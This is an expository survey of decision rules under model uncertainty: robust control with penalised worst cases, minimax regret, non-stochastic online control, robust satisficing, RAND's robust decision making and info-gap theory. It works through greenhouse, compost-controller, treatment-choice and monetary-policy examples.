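The axioms describe a decision maker with two rankings, one for her judgments and one for her choices. She judges f to be at least as good as g only if its penalised value is at least as high for every structured model. Otherwise she may make no judgment. In the 2021 version of the paper, Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues connect the two rankings with two main axioms. *Consistency* requires her choices to respect her judgments. *Caution* requires her to take a sure outcome over an uncertain option unless she judges the uncertain option at least as good. Further axioms tie both rankings to the structured models. For example, she must judge two options equally good if they give the same result with probability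 1 under every structured model. These axioms, together with technical conditions, hold exactly when she chooses by a criterion of the form above.

The correction example shows how the two fears have different effects. Suppose all three certificates describe normal errors and θ = 4/9. Fear of ambiguity alone would make the designer plan for the poor batch and choose k = 0.2. But she also fears that the certificates are wrong, so she lets the opponent inflate the variance from 4 to about 6.2, which lowers k to 0.14. Yet k = 0.14 has a higher expected loss than k = 0.2 under each of the three certificates.

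Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues use this to test whether someone fears misspecification. They call a decision maker *misspecification neutral* if she follows her structured models whenever they agree on which of two options has the higher expected utility. They prove that, among people who use their criterion, only those who apply the plain worst-case rule to the structured models are neutral. A designer can therefore pick 0.14 without making an arithmetic mistake, but she needs a reason to think that the certificates could all be wrong in the same direction. The 2025 version adds that the original certainty independence axiom would force neutrality, so the weaker one is necessary here.

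One could also penalize the opponent at different rates for distorting the prior and distorting the likelihood, as Hansen and Sargent do. They show that if the two rates are equal, both penalties use relative entropy, and the utility doesn't depend directly on the unknown parameter, then the problem reduces to distorting a single predictive distribution, and doubt about the prior can't be distinguished from doubt about the likelihood. This predictive distribution is the average of the models weighted by their current probabilities.

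### Sims's critique

Sims objects to worst-case methods because they violate the sure-thing principle and can imply priors that nobody would accept. He also criticises economists for assigning the same worst-case prior to a central bank and to the private agents in its model. Shortcuts may describe quite well how someone buys a washing machine, but a central bank has the time and staff to do better.

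The formula for exponential tilting gives part of the answer. Because the logarithm is increasing, ranking rules by θ log E_q[e^(L/θ)] is the same as ranking them by E_q[e^(L/θ)], which is an ordinary expected loss under the reference model with e^(L/θ) as the loss. A decision maker with one reference model, all of which the opponent may distort, therefore satisfies the sure-thing principle. This argument does not hold if the opponent may distort only some of the probabilities, as in the correction example, or if there are several structured models.

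The penalty also makes the worst case less extreme. In the two-model test with unequal payoffs, the unrestricted worst-case rule implied a probability of 0.22 for model 1. Hansen and Sargent show that if the decision maker starts from a baseline of 0.51 and the opponent is penalized for changing it, the implied probability lies between 0.51 and 0.22, depending on the size of the penalty. This keeps the implied prior closer to one that she finds plausible, which partly answers Sims's objection.

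Sims's complaint that the robust studies leave out the bigger questions is harder to answer. For example, he worries that a very low inflation target could lead to a deflationary spiral, because a bad shock might push interest rates close to zero and leave the central bank without control of prices. The models in the studies he reviews are linear approximations that ignore the lower limit on interest rates. An opponent who may distort the shocks could imitate a spiral, but only as a run of improbable shocks, and the penalty would be the same as for any equally improbable sequence. The penalty reflects how far a distortion departs from the reference model, so it can't give extra weight to a danger that economists have good reasons to expect but left out of that model.

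### Caution or aggression in monetary policy

In 1967, the economist William Brainard showed that a policy maker who is unsure how strongly a policy works should use less of it. Suppose she wants to close a gap y with a policy x whose effect is ax, where a has mean ā and variance σ². Minimising the average of (y − ax)² gives

x = āy/(ā² + σ²).

With ā = 1 and σ² = 0.25, she should aim to close only 80% of the gap. A larger action adds more variance because the uncertainty multiplies the action. The correction example has the same structure, with k multiplying the sensor noise. Its solution, k = 1/(1 + v), is Brainard's formula with ā = 1 and σ² = v.

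Sims uses this formula to show how much a convenient model can leave out. Suppose the gap is usually 10 and varies by about 1. At σ² = 0.25, uncertainty lowers the policy by 2 on average, but lowers its response to a variation of 1 by only 0.2. The robust monetary studies describe the economy in deviations from its usual state, so they capture the smaller effect but leave out the reduction of 2 in the average policy.

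Some of those studies recommend less cautious policies. In 1999, Alexei Onatski and James Stock applied worst-case methods to a small model of the US economy. In most of their cases, the robust rule moved interest rates more aggressively than the rule that was optimal if the model was right.

The compost example shows how this can happen. An uncorrected deviation grows by 20% between readings, and the ordinary optimum is K = 0.79. With normal disturbances of variance 1 and θ = 8, K rises to 1.00. In the worst case for this controller, the disturbances have a variance of about 2.2 and push each deviation about a quarter of its size further in its current direction. Uncorrected deviations then persist for longer, so correcting them early is more useful. If a central bank fears that inflation is more persistent than its model implies, it has the same reason to act strongly.

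The direction of the change depends on which part of the model is uncertain, and this is also true in a Bayesian analysis. If the growth coefficient in the compost example varies independently from step to step, with mean 1.2 and variance 0.1, minimising the average cost gives K = 0.83, which is also above 0.79. If the strength of the heaters varied instead, Brainard's reason for caution would apply, because the uncertainty would multiply the action.

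## The regret view: staying close to the best rule in hindsight

With a poor sensor, the greenhouse designer's expected loss is at least 0.80, even if she knows the batch and picks the best k. With a good sensor, she can reduce it to 0.20. The minimax rule treats these losses alike, although most of the 0.80 comes from the sensor, not her choice. In *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, Manski quotes Savage's 1951 complaint that minimax is "ultra-pessimistic" and can lead people to ignore any amount of relevant evidence.

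Savage proposed judging a rule by its *regret*, which is its loss minus the loss of the best rule for the true distribution. The *minimax-regret* rule minimizes the largest regret over the ambiguity set. It needs no prior, and regret excludes losses that no rule could have avoided.

Suppose that every greenhouse with a good sensor also has a leaky vent, which adds 1 to the loss whatever the controller does. The leak still moves the minimax choice of k from 0.2 to 0.52, because the good batch now has the largest loss for small values of k. But it adds the same amount to the loss of every rule, so it cancels out of the regret and out of a Bayesian's comparisons between rules.

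### Regret in the correction example

The best fraction for a known v is 1/(1 + v), with a loss of v/(1 + v). Subtracting this from the expected loss and completing the square gives

regret = (1 − k)² + k²v − v/(1 + v) = (1 + v)(k − 1/(1 + v))².

Regret is therefore the squared distance from the best fraction, multiplied by 1 + v. The same distance produces four times as much regret with a poor sensor as with a good one.

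As k rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the regret falls for the good batch and rises for the poor one. The larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

1.25(0.8 − k)² = 5(k − 0.2)², so k = 0.4.

The table compares this choice with three earlier ones.

| Fraction k | Regret, v = 0.25 | Regret, v = 1 | Regret, v = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (minimax) | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| 0.364 (Bayes, equal weights) | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
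| 0.4 (minimax regret) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 (best for the good batch) | 0.00 | 0.18 | 1.80 |

The losses at k = 0.4 are 0.40, 0.52 and 1.00. The designer can also check this choice with a prior, as she did for the minimax rule. If the good batch has weight 2/3 and the poor batch 1/3, the mean variance is 1.5 and the Bayes choice is k = 0.4. Its average regret under that prior is 0.2, and its regret is no higher for any batch, which confirms that 0.4 minimises the maximum regret. Under this least favourable prior, the designer is unsure which sensor she has, whereas the one for minimax loss put all its weight on the poor batch.

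The designer who minimizes regret would accept up to 0.2 of added loss per correction for a test that identified the sensor's batch before she set k, because the test would remove all her regret. The minimax designer would accept no added loss for it.

Minimax regret can also select a setting that does worse than switching the controller off. With a poor sensor, the loss of 1.00 is exactly what she would get with the controller off. If the poor batch had a variance of 8 instead of 4, the minimax-regret choice would be k = 0.30, and its loss with a poor sensor would be 1.20. She would be accepting that possible harm because leaving the controller off would give up a larger gain if the sensor were good. Someone who must never do worse than with the controller off needs a different criterion.

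### When the menu changes

Regret depends on what else the designer could have done, so removing options she didn't want can change her choice. Suppose the heater's manufacturer forbids any k above 0.5. She can still choose 0.4, and its losses haven't changed. But with a good sensor, the lowest loss available rises from 0.20 to 0.3125, at k = 0.5. Her regret with a good sensor therefore falls by 0.1125 for every remaining k, which lets her lower k to reduce her regret with a poor one. The two regrets are now equal at k = 0.36, so she chooses that instead of 0.4.

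This violates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which requires someone who would not choose an option from a menu to still not choose it when more options are added. The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret on this ground in 1954.

Comparing options in pairs can also produce a cycle. Suppose rule A loses 0, 1 and 3 under three models, rule B loses 3, 0 and 1, and rule C loses 1, 3 and 0. If only A and B are available, A's maximum regret is 2 and B's is 3, so a decision-maker who minimizes maximum regret picks A. She would likewise pick B over C and C over A. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) raises the practical concern that menu dependence leaves a planner's choice between projects from several firms open to gaming. For instance, a firm could enter a proposal that it doesn't expect to win but that makes a rival's project look bad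 in one scenario.

Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, replies that a prescription should help with the choice someone actually faces. His example is a farmer who must decide what to plant without knowing costs, yields or prices. The farmer wants a good profit from the available crops, and gains nothing by being consistent with what he would have planted if other crops had been available. Manski points out that Chernoff appealed only to intuition and never argued that minimax-regret decisions lead to worse results. Manski doesn't claim that minimax regret is uniquely rational, and he considers any choice that respects dominance reasonable.

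*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses a weaker axiom that regret can satisfy. If a menu already contains a best option for every state, adding more options must not change the choice among the original ones. In the greenhouse, the designer can drop every k above 0.8 without affecting her choice, since none of them is best for any batch. The axiom does not cover removing every k above 0.5, because that would remove the best k for the good batch.

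Manski's reply works well for a single choice from a fixed menu, but less well if a rival can add options or if it's unclear what the menu contains. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) considers whether options that someone has already given up should still count. If the greenhouse owner turned down a better sensor last year and can no longer buy it, including it in the comparison might still change this year's k.

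### Choosing treatments with missing outcomes

Manski mainly uses the criterion to choose treatments for a population. Suppose 60% of patients received treatment A and 70% of them recovered, while 40% received treatment B and half of them recovered. Nobody randomised the patients, so doctors may have given B to the sicker ones. The records don't show how each group would have done on the other treatment, and more records of the same kind wouldn't either.

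If everyone had received A, the recovery rate would have been between 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, if none of the other patients had recovered, and 0.82, if all of them had. For B, the same reasoning gives a range from 0.20 to 0.80, so either treatment could be better.

A planner who maximises the lowest possible recovery rate gives everyone A, because that rate is 0.42 for A and 0.20 for B. Under minimax regret, she minimises the larger of two possible losses. If she gives a fraction d of patients B, she could lose up to 0.38(1 − d) by using A when B is better, and up to 0.62d by using B when A is better. The larger loss is smallest when the two are equal, so she chooses d = 0.38. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* gives the general formula and describes the split as a way to avoid relying on a single treatment.

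*Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that when it is unclear which of two actions is better, the minimax-regret solution always mixes them. In this example, mixing lowers the largest regret from 0.38 to 0.24, but the planner has to treat similar patients differently, which some people would find hard to defend.

The minimax-regret and maximin rules differ more sharply when the planner has trial data. Suppose the current treatment cures half of patients and a new one has an unknown cure rate. Any rule that might adopt the new treatment does worse than keeping the current one for some possible cure rates, so a maximin planner never adopts it, however well the trial goes. Manski reports that the minimax-regret rule is close to choosing whichever treatment did better.

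Regret here is the probability of choosing the wrong treatment times the loss from that mistake. Even a trial with one patient substantially reduces the maximum regret. If the planner adopts the new treatment only when this patient recovers, her regret is at most 0.0625, compared with up to 0.5 if she never adopts it. When the true cure rate is 0.75, she wrongly rejects the new treatment a quarter of the time, and the loss from that mistake is 0.25, so her regret is 0.0625.

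Minimax-regret rules can ignore data too. Manski cites a 2009 result by Jörg Stoye for patients who differ on a continuous characteristic, such as weight. If the planner assumes no connection between the responses of people with different weights, the minimax-regret rule doesn't use the trial data. The regret guarantee is also narrower than a policymaker might expect. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) stresses that it covers a procedure's average performance over possible samples, so it doesn't show how good the recommendation from the actual sample is.

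### Competing with the best fixed controller

Researchers have used the same comparison with hindsight in regret bounds for learners with imprecise models and in minimax-regret training of agents. A feedback controller acts thousands of times, so it can learn from past disturbances. Agarwal, Bullins and colleagues (2019) developed the setting known as *non-stochastic control* in *Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances*.

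The system is xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ, where an adversary picks the disturbances wₜ. Agarwal and colleagues assume that the controller knows A and B and sees the state exactly, and that no disturbance exceeds a fixed size W. The cost at each step can be any convex function with a bounded slope, and the adversary may change it from step to step. Regret is the total cost over T steps minus the total cost of the best fixed linear controller, u = −Kx, for the disturbances that occurred.

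One could try to learn K directly, but K affects the deviation in a complicated way. In the compost example, a fraction (1.2 − K)ⁱ of each disturbance remains after i further steps, so the cost need not be convex in K. Agarwal and colleagues instead keep a stabilising K fixed and add a weighted sum of the last H disturbances:

uₜ = −Kxₜ + M₁wₜ₋₁ + … + M_H wₜ₋H.

The controller can calculate each past disturbance from wₜ₋₁ = xₜ − Axₜ₋₁ − Buₜ₋₁. The state is linear in the weights M, so the cost is convex in M, and a downhill search can find the best weights.

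At each step, the algorithm acts, observes the new state and calculates the latest disturbance. It then calculates what the cost would have been if it had used its current weights for the last H steps. Finally, it adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this cost fastest, keeping them within fixed limits. H grows with the logarithm of T, and the adjustments shrink in proportion to 1/√T.

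The theorem bounds regret by a constant times GW²√T log T, where G reflects how steep the costs are. Regret is measured against the best linear controller among those that make deviations decay at some minimum rate. Since √T log T grows more slowly than T, the average extra cost per step approaches zero. *Logarithmic Regret for Adversarial Online Control* (2020) reduces the growth to logarithmic when the costs are known quadratic functions, and *Online Control of Linear Systems under Unbounded Noise* (2024) uses the same kind of policy without assuming a fixed limit on the disturbances.

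The compost example, with a cost of x² + u² per step, allows a comparison with the standard controllers. Because the sensor is perfect, the LQG controller reduces to K = 0.79. The fixed controllers in the comparison must shrink deviations by at least 20% per step, so K lies between 0.4 and 2. The table gives long-run average costs.

| Disturbances | LQG, K = 0.79 | H-infinity, K = 1.2 | Best fixed K in hindsight |
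|---|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1 at random | 1.95 | 2.44 | 1.95 (K = 0.79) |
| always +1 | 4.63 | 2.44 | 1.54 (K = 2) |

In the long run, the online algorithm's average cost can't stay above the value in the last column of either row, even though it has no advance information about the kind of disturbance. Under the steady push, its average cost can be lower than that value, because its weights can adjust to provide a constant amount of cooling. The lowest possible average is 0.96.

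The guarantee applies only over the long run, and the theorem doesn't limit the cost of any particular step while the algorithm is learning. The constant in the theorem is larger when the system has more dimensions or when deviations die away more slowly.

### Competing with a controller that sees the future

A controller that does nearly as well as the best fixed controller still does badly if every fixed controller does badly. Suppose the compost greenhouse alternates between long stretches of random disturbances and long stretches of steady push. The best single K is about 1.2, with an average cost of 2.44. Switching between K = 0.79 and K = 2 at the right times would lower the average cost to about 1.75.

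Goel and Hassibi (2020), in *Regret-optimal control in dynamic environments*, give this kind of alternation as a reason for a more demanding benchmark. They compare the controller with the best sequence of actions that someone could choose knowing every disturbance in advance. Regret against this clairvoyant controller can grow in proportion to time, so they measure it per unit of disturbance energy and look for the controller that minimises

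the largest value of (cost − clairvoyant cost)/‖w‖².

The method builds on H-infinity control. Keeping the regret below γ²‖w‖² is the same as requiring

cost ≤ γ²‖w‖² + clairvoyant cost.

The clairvoyant cost is quadratic in the disturbances, so the whole right-hand side is too. The designer can therefore rewrite it as the energy of a new signal that a filter produces from w. Keeping the cost below this energy is an ordinary H-infinity problem, in a system with twice as many state variables because the filter has its own. The designer then looks for the lowest achievable γ, as before.

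The resulting theorem guarantees a regret of at most γ²‖w‖² for every sequence of disturbances. It assumes linear dynamics and quadratic costs, which can change over time but which the designer must know in advance. The controller must also observe the disturbances or calculate them from the states. *Regret-optimal measurement-feedback control* (2020) poses the corresponding problem for noisy measurements.

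For systems that don't change over time, Sabag, Lale and colleagues (2021), in *Regret-Optimal LQR Control*, found explicit formulas. They also proved that no nonlinear controller can achieve a lower worst-case regret. With one state variable and unit costs, the smallest possible regret per unit of energy is

P²/((1 + P)(1 − a²)²),

where P is the solution of the ordinary Riccati equation and a is the factor by which the LQG controller multiplies a deviation at each step. In the compost example, P = 1.95 and a = 0.41, so the regret is 1.85. The controller is

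uₜ = −0.79xₜ − 0.32wₜ₋₁.

This controller is the LQG controller plus an extra response to the latest disturbance. It therefore responds to a new one-degree disturbance with 1.12 degrees of correction, compared with 0.79 for the LQG controller and 1.2 for the H-infinity controller.

| Controller | Average cost, random disturbances of variance 1 | Largest cost per unit of energy | Largest regret per unit of energy |
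|---|---|---|---|
| LQG | 1.95 | 4.63 | 3.66 |
| Regret-optimal | 2.26 | 2.81 | 1.85 |
| H-infinity | 2.44 | 2.44 | 2.27 |

The regret-optimal controller is about 16% worse than the LQG controller under random disturbances and about 15% worse than the H-infinity controller in the worst case. In simulations by Sabag and colleagues, it also generally came close to the best possible value on both measures. It is a sensible compromise for a designer who doesn't know which kind of disturbance to expect.

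A controller with low regret can still incur large costs when the clairvoyant controller does badly, because regret measures only the difference between their costs. *Optimal Competitive-Ratio Control* (2022) studies a related criterion that uses the ratio of the two costs instead.

Both kinds of regret assume that the disturbances would have been the same whatever the controller did. This is reasonable for gusts of cold air. But if the compost ferments faster than the model predicts, part of each "disturbance" is the model's error multiplied by the deviation, so a different controller would have faced different disturbances. The hindsight comparison is then meaningless, and the designer has to rely on the small-gain theorem. The regret-optimal loop amplifies disturbances by a factor of at most 1.14, so it stays stable for errors of up to 0.87 in the growth coefficient, compared with 0.59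 for the LQG controller and 1 for the H-infinity controller.

### Learning from data of unknown quality

Regret also gives a way to form beliefs from evidence of unknown reliability. Suppose a designer wants to know whether a vent is open and starts with even odds that it is. She has n independent indications, each correct with the same probability π, but she knows only that π is between ½ (pure noise) and 1 (always right). Che, Li and Luo study this problem in *Learning Against Nature* (2026). They reject the maxmin utility criterion because its worst case is π = ½, which would lead the designer to ignore the data.

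The regret view instead compares the designer's belief with that of an "oracle" who sees the same indications and knows π. In the simplest version, regret is the average squared difference between the two beliefs. The designer commits to a rule for forming beliefs before she sees the data, and nature chooses π to make her regret as large as possible.

After one indication that the vent is open, the oracle's belief is π, which could be anything from 0.5 to 1. The designer's best answer is 0.75, which is never off by more than 0.25. The least favourable prior puts equal weight on π = 0.5 and π = 1.

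With more data, this prior would be too easy on her, because a mixture of "open" and "shut" indications would prove that π isn't 1. For large n, nature chooses pure noise with probability 0.524 and otherwise sets

π = ½ + 0.799/√n.

With 10,000 indications, this is 0.508. If the source were much more reliable, the designer could recognize that from the data and would learn about the vent as well as the oracle does. If it were much less reliable, even the oracle would learn almost nothing from it, so ignoring the data would cause hardly any regret. At the chosen level, the evidence may be worth following, but the designer can't be sure, and her regret stays above zero however large n is. Che and colleagues prove that the 1/√n rate also holds for any finite set of signals and a wide class of measures of regret.

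This worst case is rather artificial, because nature makes the source less reliable when the designer plans to collect more data. If π is fixed and above ½, she eventually learns whether the vent is open, but more slowly than the oracle. The oracle's mean squared error shrinks at least exponentially in n, while hers shrinks in proportion to

e^(−C√n), with C = 3.2(2π − 1).

In large samples, the designer needs about four times as many indications to reduce a small error to its square, say from one in a thousand to one in a million, while the oracle needs at most about twice as many.

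Her caution shows only in large samples, where she almost always draws weaker conclusions than the oracle because she still allows for the possibility that the source is barely better than noise. With little data, she can draw stronger conclusions than the oracle. For example, after a single indication from a source with π = 0.6, the oracle's belief is 0.6 and hers is 0.75.

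## The satisficing view: good enough under every assumed distribution

With k = 0.4, the minimax-regret choice, the greenhouse designer has an expected loss of 1.00 if the sensor is poor. Suppose the plants can stand an expected loss of at most 0.9. She may then care more about staying within that limit, whichever batch she has, than about finding the best k by some criterion. In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon called settling for a good enough option *satisficing*. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, propose "robust satisficing" as a standard of rational choice for people who lack reliable probabilities. They would decide what outcome is good enough, then look for the option that produces it under the widest set of circumstances.

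In the correction example, k must satisfy

(1 − k)² + k²v ≤ 0.9

for all three variances. The poor batch is the most demanding, and it allows any k from 0.059 to 0.341. The minimax choice of 0.2 passes, while the equal-weights Bayesian choice of 0.364 narrowly fails. If the limit were below 0.80, no k would pass, and the designer would need a better sensor or hardier plants.

### Testing a monetary rule on rival models

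Economists disagree about how the economy works, so a central bank can check whether a rule for setting interest rates gives acceptable results in several rival models. *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models* (Levin and Williams, 2003) does this with three models of the US economy. In the New Keynesian model, people look ahead, and inflation and output have no momentum of their own. In the Rudebusch–Svensson model, inflation and output depend only on the past, and interest rates take years to have their full effect. In Jeffrey Fuhrer's model, which lies between these two, people look ahead but adjust their spending slowly.

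The loss is

Var(inflation) + λ Var(output gap) + φ Var(change in the interest rate),

where the output gap is the difference between actual and potential output. The rule sets the interest rate from last quarter's rate, average inflation over the past year and the current output gap, so tuning it means choosing three coefficients. For each model, Levin and Williams found the best coefficients and then tried them in the other two. They also found the coefficients with the lowest average loss across the models and those with the lowest maximum loss. The table shows how far each rule's loss exceeds the lowest loss any policy could achieve in that model, for λ = 1 and φ = 0.5.

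| Rule | New Keynesian | Fuhrer | Rudebusch–Svensson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for New Keynesian | 4% | 48% | unstable |
| Best for Fuhrer | 24% | 10% | 581% |
| Best for Rudebusch–Svensson | 50% | 32% | 1% |
| Lowest average loss | 26% | 15% | 12% |
| Lowest maximum loss | 27% | 10% | 89% |

To judge these numbers, Levin and Williams note that the loss in the 1970s was about 125% higher than in the 1990s. They therefore suggest that an excess of 25% or even 50% might be satisfactory, but one much above 100% would be unacceptable.

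By this standard, the rule tuned to the New Keynesian model fails badly. It responds more than one-for-one to last quarter's interest rate, so any increase tends to build on itself. This works when people expect the later increases and respond in advance. In the Rudebusch–Svensson model nobody looks ahead, so the same rule makes the economy swing more and more widely.

The rule with the lowest average loss does well in all three models. The minimax rule does much worse in the Rudebusch–Svensson model because the lowest achievable loss is 19.5 in Fuhrer's model, compared with 11.3 in Rudebusch and Svensson's. Minimising the largest loss therefore depends mostly on Fuhrer's model, and the loss in the Rudebusch–Svensson model can rise to the same level without affecting the maximum. Savage's complaint about unavoidable losses applies here too.

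No rule does well in all three models if the central bank cares only about inflation and steady interest rates (λ = 0). With φ = 0.5, even the rule with the lowest average loss produces losses 127%, 61% and 38% above the best achievable in each model. The best response to the output gap differs between the models. In the Rudebusch–Svensson model, interest rates affect inflation only through output, so a strong response is useful. In the other two, expectations also affect inflation, and the best response is close to zero.

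Levin and Williams call a model *fault tolerant* if its loss rises only slowly as the rule moves away from that model's optimum. A rule acceptable in every model exists only if the models' ranges of acceptable rules overlap. They suggest imagining a policy committee whose members each believe a different model. With λ above zero, the members can agree on a rule that none of them considers ideal.

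They also tried the lowest-average rules in five models that were not used in the tuning. With λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, the excess losses ranged from 5% to 52%, which they describe as reasonable but not stellar. This is encouraging, though all five models include some forward-looking behaviour and assume that monetary policy works mainly through interest rates.

### Robust decision making

*Robust decision making*, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed at the RAND Corporation, uses computers to test a plan in hundreds or thousands of scenarios. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

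Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, explain the steps using a 2000 climate policy study by David Robalino and Lempert, which compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of the two. Robalino and Lempert built a simulated economy and selected 1,611 plausible combinations of values for its uncertain parameters. They then varied the five parameters that mattered most and calculated each policy's regret in every scenario. The combined policy could do better than the tax alone if people's preferences varied and either the new technologies became cheaper at scale or people learned about them by adopting them. In the method's final step, analysts look for scenarios outside the sample that would overturn the recommendation, and revise the policies if they find any.

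The greenhouse designer could do the same on a small scale. Suppose she starts with k = 0.5 and tests the controller at many different variances. Her loss exceeds the 0.9 limit whenever v is above 2.6. She could lower k, but knowing that noise causes the failure might also lead her to an option that was not on the original list, which is to buy a second sensor from the same batch and average the two readings. If their errors are independent, this halves the variance and, with k = 0.5, reduces her loss for the poor batch to 0.75, which is lower than any k can achieve with one sensor.

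Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, compared robust plans with optimal and precautionary ones for a lakeside town that gains from activities that pollute the lake with phosphorus. Above some unknown concentration, phosphorus already in the lake starts to recycle and the water turns murky. The three robust approaches they tried led to similar plans.

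ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), a university course exercise, reruns part of the comparison. The threshold could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, and the town's best guess is about 0.8. Strategy A, which is optimal if the town fully trusts its evidence, starts at 0.31 units of pollution a year and rises by up to 0.027 each year. Strategy G starts at 0.01, rises by at most 0.01 each year and keeps a larger safety margin.

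| True threshold | Value of A | Value of G |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15.24 | 7.27 |
| 0.3 | −310.81 | −17.38 |

With a threshold of 0.3, Strategy A typically turns the lake murky in the first year. Stopping all pollution would not clear it, because recycling and natural inflow would keep the average concentration near 0.44. The town loses about 8 if it chooses G when A is better, and about 293 if it chooses A when G is better. If these were the only two possibilities, A would be the better choice only if the odds that its assumptions were right were above about 37 to 1.

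Lempert and Collins treated a regret of up to 12 as acceptable. In the rerun, strategy A exceeds that limit if the threshold is below 0.6, while strategy G stays within it throughout. The rerun is only a guide to the original results, because it did not fully reproduce the paper and used settings for G estimated from a graph. It also calculated regret from these two strategies alone, whereas the paper considered seven.

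### Info-gap theory

Robust decision making needs a range of scenarios. *Info-gap theory*, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, starts with a best guess and asks how wrong it can be before a rule breaks a stated limit. Let Q(h) be the set of possibilities within a distance h of the guess. The sets grow with h, which Ben-Haim calls the *horizon of uncertainty*. In Ben-Haim, in *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*, the robustness of a rule r with a loss limit L is

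the largest h for which the loss of r is at most L everywhere in Q(h).

The designer chooses the rule with the greatest robustness.

For the greenhouse, suppose she takes the middling batch as her best guess, so that Q(h) contains all variances within h of 1. Rearranging the loss condition shows that a given k tolerates variances up to

v = (L − (1 − k)²)/k².

Setting the derivative to zero gives k = 1 − L, which tolerates a variance of L/(1 − L). With a limit of 0.9, she chooses k = 0.1 and can tolerate a variance of 9, so her robustness is 8.

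| Loss limit | k | Largest tolerated variance | Loss, v = 0.25 | Loss, v = 1 | Loss, v = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.500 | 1.250 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.650 | 0.680 | 0.800 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.813 | 0.820 | 0.850 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.903 | 0.905 | 0.913 |

If she demands the lowest loss possible under her best guess, 0.5, she has no robustness. Ben-Haim proves that, in general, a less demanding limit never reduces robustness and usually increases it.

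Each row is also the minimax rule for variances up to the tolerated one, but an info-gap designer starts from the loss and finds the largest variance she can allow. The info-gap version is easier to use if she knows what the plants can stand but not how bad a sensor could be.

The sets can also contain whole distributions. In *Tests of the Mean with Distributional Uncertainty* (Ben-Haim, 2009), an analyst guesses the distribution of a test statistic, and Q(h) contains every distribution whose cumulative probabilities differ from the guess by at most h. Suppose the analyst designs a test to give false alarms 1% of the time but can accept 5%. The test then tolerates an error in the cumulative probabilities equal to the difference between the two rates, 0.04. This holds for any test statistic, and the analyst doesn't need to know which assumption has failed.

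### Sniedovich's objection

In 2010, the operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich objected that info-gap robustness is a form of *stability radius*, a measure that dates from the early 1960s. The stability radius of a system is the size of the largest ball around its assumed parameters in which it remains stable. Info-gap theory replaces "remains stable" with "stays within the loss limit". Sniedovich argued that info-gap robustness is a local version of Wald's worst-case analysis, suited to small errors around a good estimate. He considered it unsuitable for severe uncertainty, where the estimate may be poor and the range of possibilities vast, because it focuses on values near the estimate.

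In the compost example, the stability radius is how far the true growth factor can be from the assumed 1.2 before the controller fails. It is 1 for K = 1.2 and 1/6 for K = 0.367, so K = 1.2 is the better choice under info-gap theory. But that controller fails if the true factor is below 0.2. For example, the factor is 0 if the greenhouse is so draughty that deviations disappear by themselves. The controller with K = 1.2 then turns each deviation into a larger one of the opposite sign, while the one with K = 0.367 is stable.

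Ben-Haim's 2009 paper gives the other side of the dispute, though it doesn't answer Sniedovich directly. Ben-Haim says the analyst doesn't know how wrong the estimate is or could be at worst, so h has no fixed upper limit. For large h, his sets include very lopsided, multi-peaked and heavy-tailed distributions. This answers the charge that the method considers only small errors, but the method still depends on the estimate, because robustness measures the distance from the estimate to the nearest failure and ignores how the rule performs beyond it.

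In the other paper, Ben-Haim defends robustness by arguing that it can be a good guide to the probability of success. His "proxy theorems" give conditions under which ordering rules by robustness gives the same ranking as ordering them by the probability of staying within the limit. When those conditions hold, someone who doesn't know the probabilities can still choose the rule most likely to succeed. He applies the theorems to investment, monetary policy and animals that will starve if they lose too much energy while foraging.

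The correction example has this property. A rule succeeds whenever the variance v is at or below the largest value it tolerates, so a rule that tolerates more can't have a lower probability of success, whatever the distribution of v. The compost example lacks the property, because each controller is stable for some growth factors at which the other is not. If every factor from 0 to 1.2 were equally likely, K = 1.2 would be stable with probability 5/6 and K = 0.367 would be certain to be stable, although K = 1.2 has the larger radius.

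Ben-Haim acknowledges that more robustness doesn't always mean a higher probability of success, and cites work by Lior Davidovitch showing that any proxy theorem needs very strict conditions. He considers his own conditions loose enough to cover many important decisions. In cases like the compost example, though, whether robustness is a good guide depends on the distribution of the errors, which the designer doesn't know.

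### Who sets the limit?

Sometimes the problem sets the limit, as it does for a foraging animal. Levin and Williams took theirs from economic history, and Lempert and Collins chose theirs arbitrarily. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance from the developers of robust decision making on what counts as small regret, and presume that decision-makers have to decide for themselves.

The choice of limit matters a great deal in info-gap theory. In the greenhouse, moving the limit from 0.8 to 0.9 halves the correction. Halving it makes sense if the plants die at 0.9, but not if the designer needed some limit and picked 0.9 because it is a round number. A loss of 0.89 would then be hardly better than one of 0.91, yet she would treat the first as a success and the second as a failure.

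Another drawback of a limit on regret is that a newly invented plan can make an acceptable one unacceptable, because regret depends on which plans are available. A limit on the loss itself avoids this problem. Mogensen and Thorstad also argue against defining "good enough" by regret.

### Whether satisficing is a norm of its own

Simon's satisficer examines options one at a time and stops at the first that is good enough, which saves effort. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that saving effort can't justify robust satisficing, because it compares options that are all available at once. The philosopher Michael Slote went further and argued that one may rationally choose a good-enough option even when a better one is just as easy to choose. In the greenhouse example, his view would permit k = 0.1, although k = 0.2 has a lower loss for all three batches. Choosing k = 0.1 is better only if the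 variance exceeds about 5.7.

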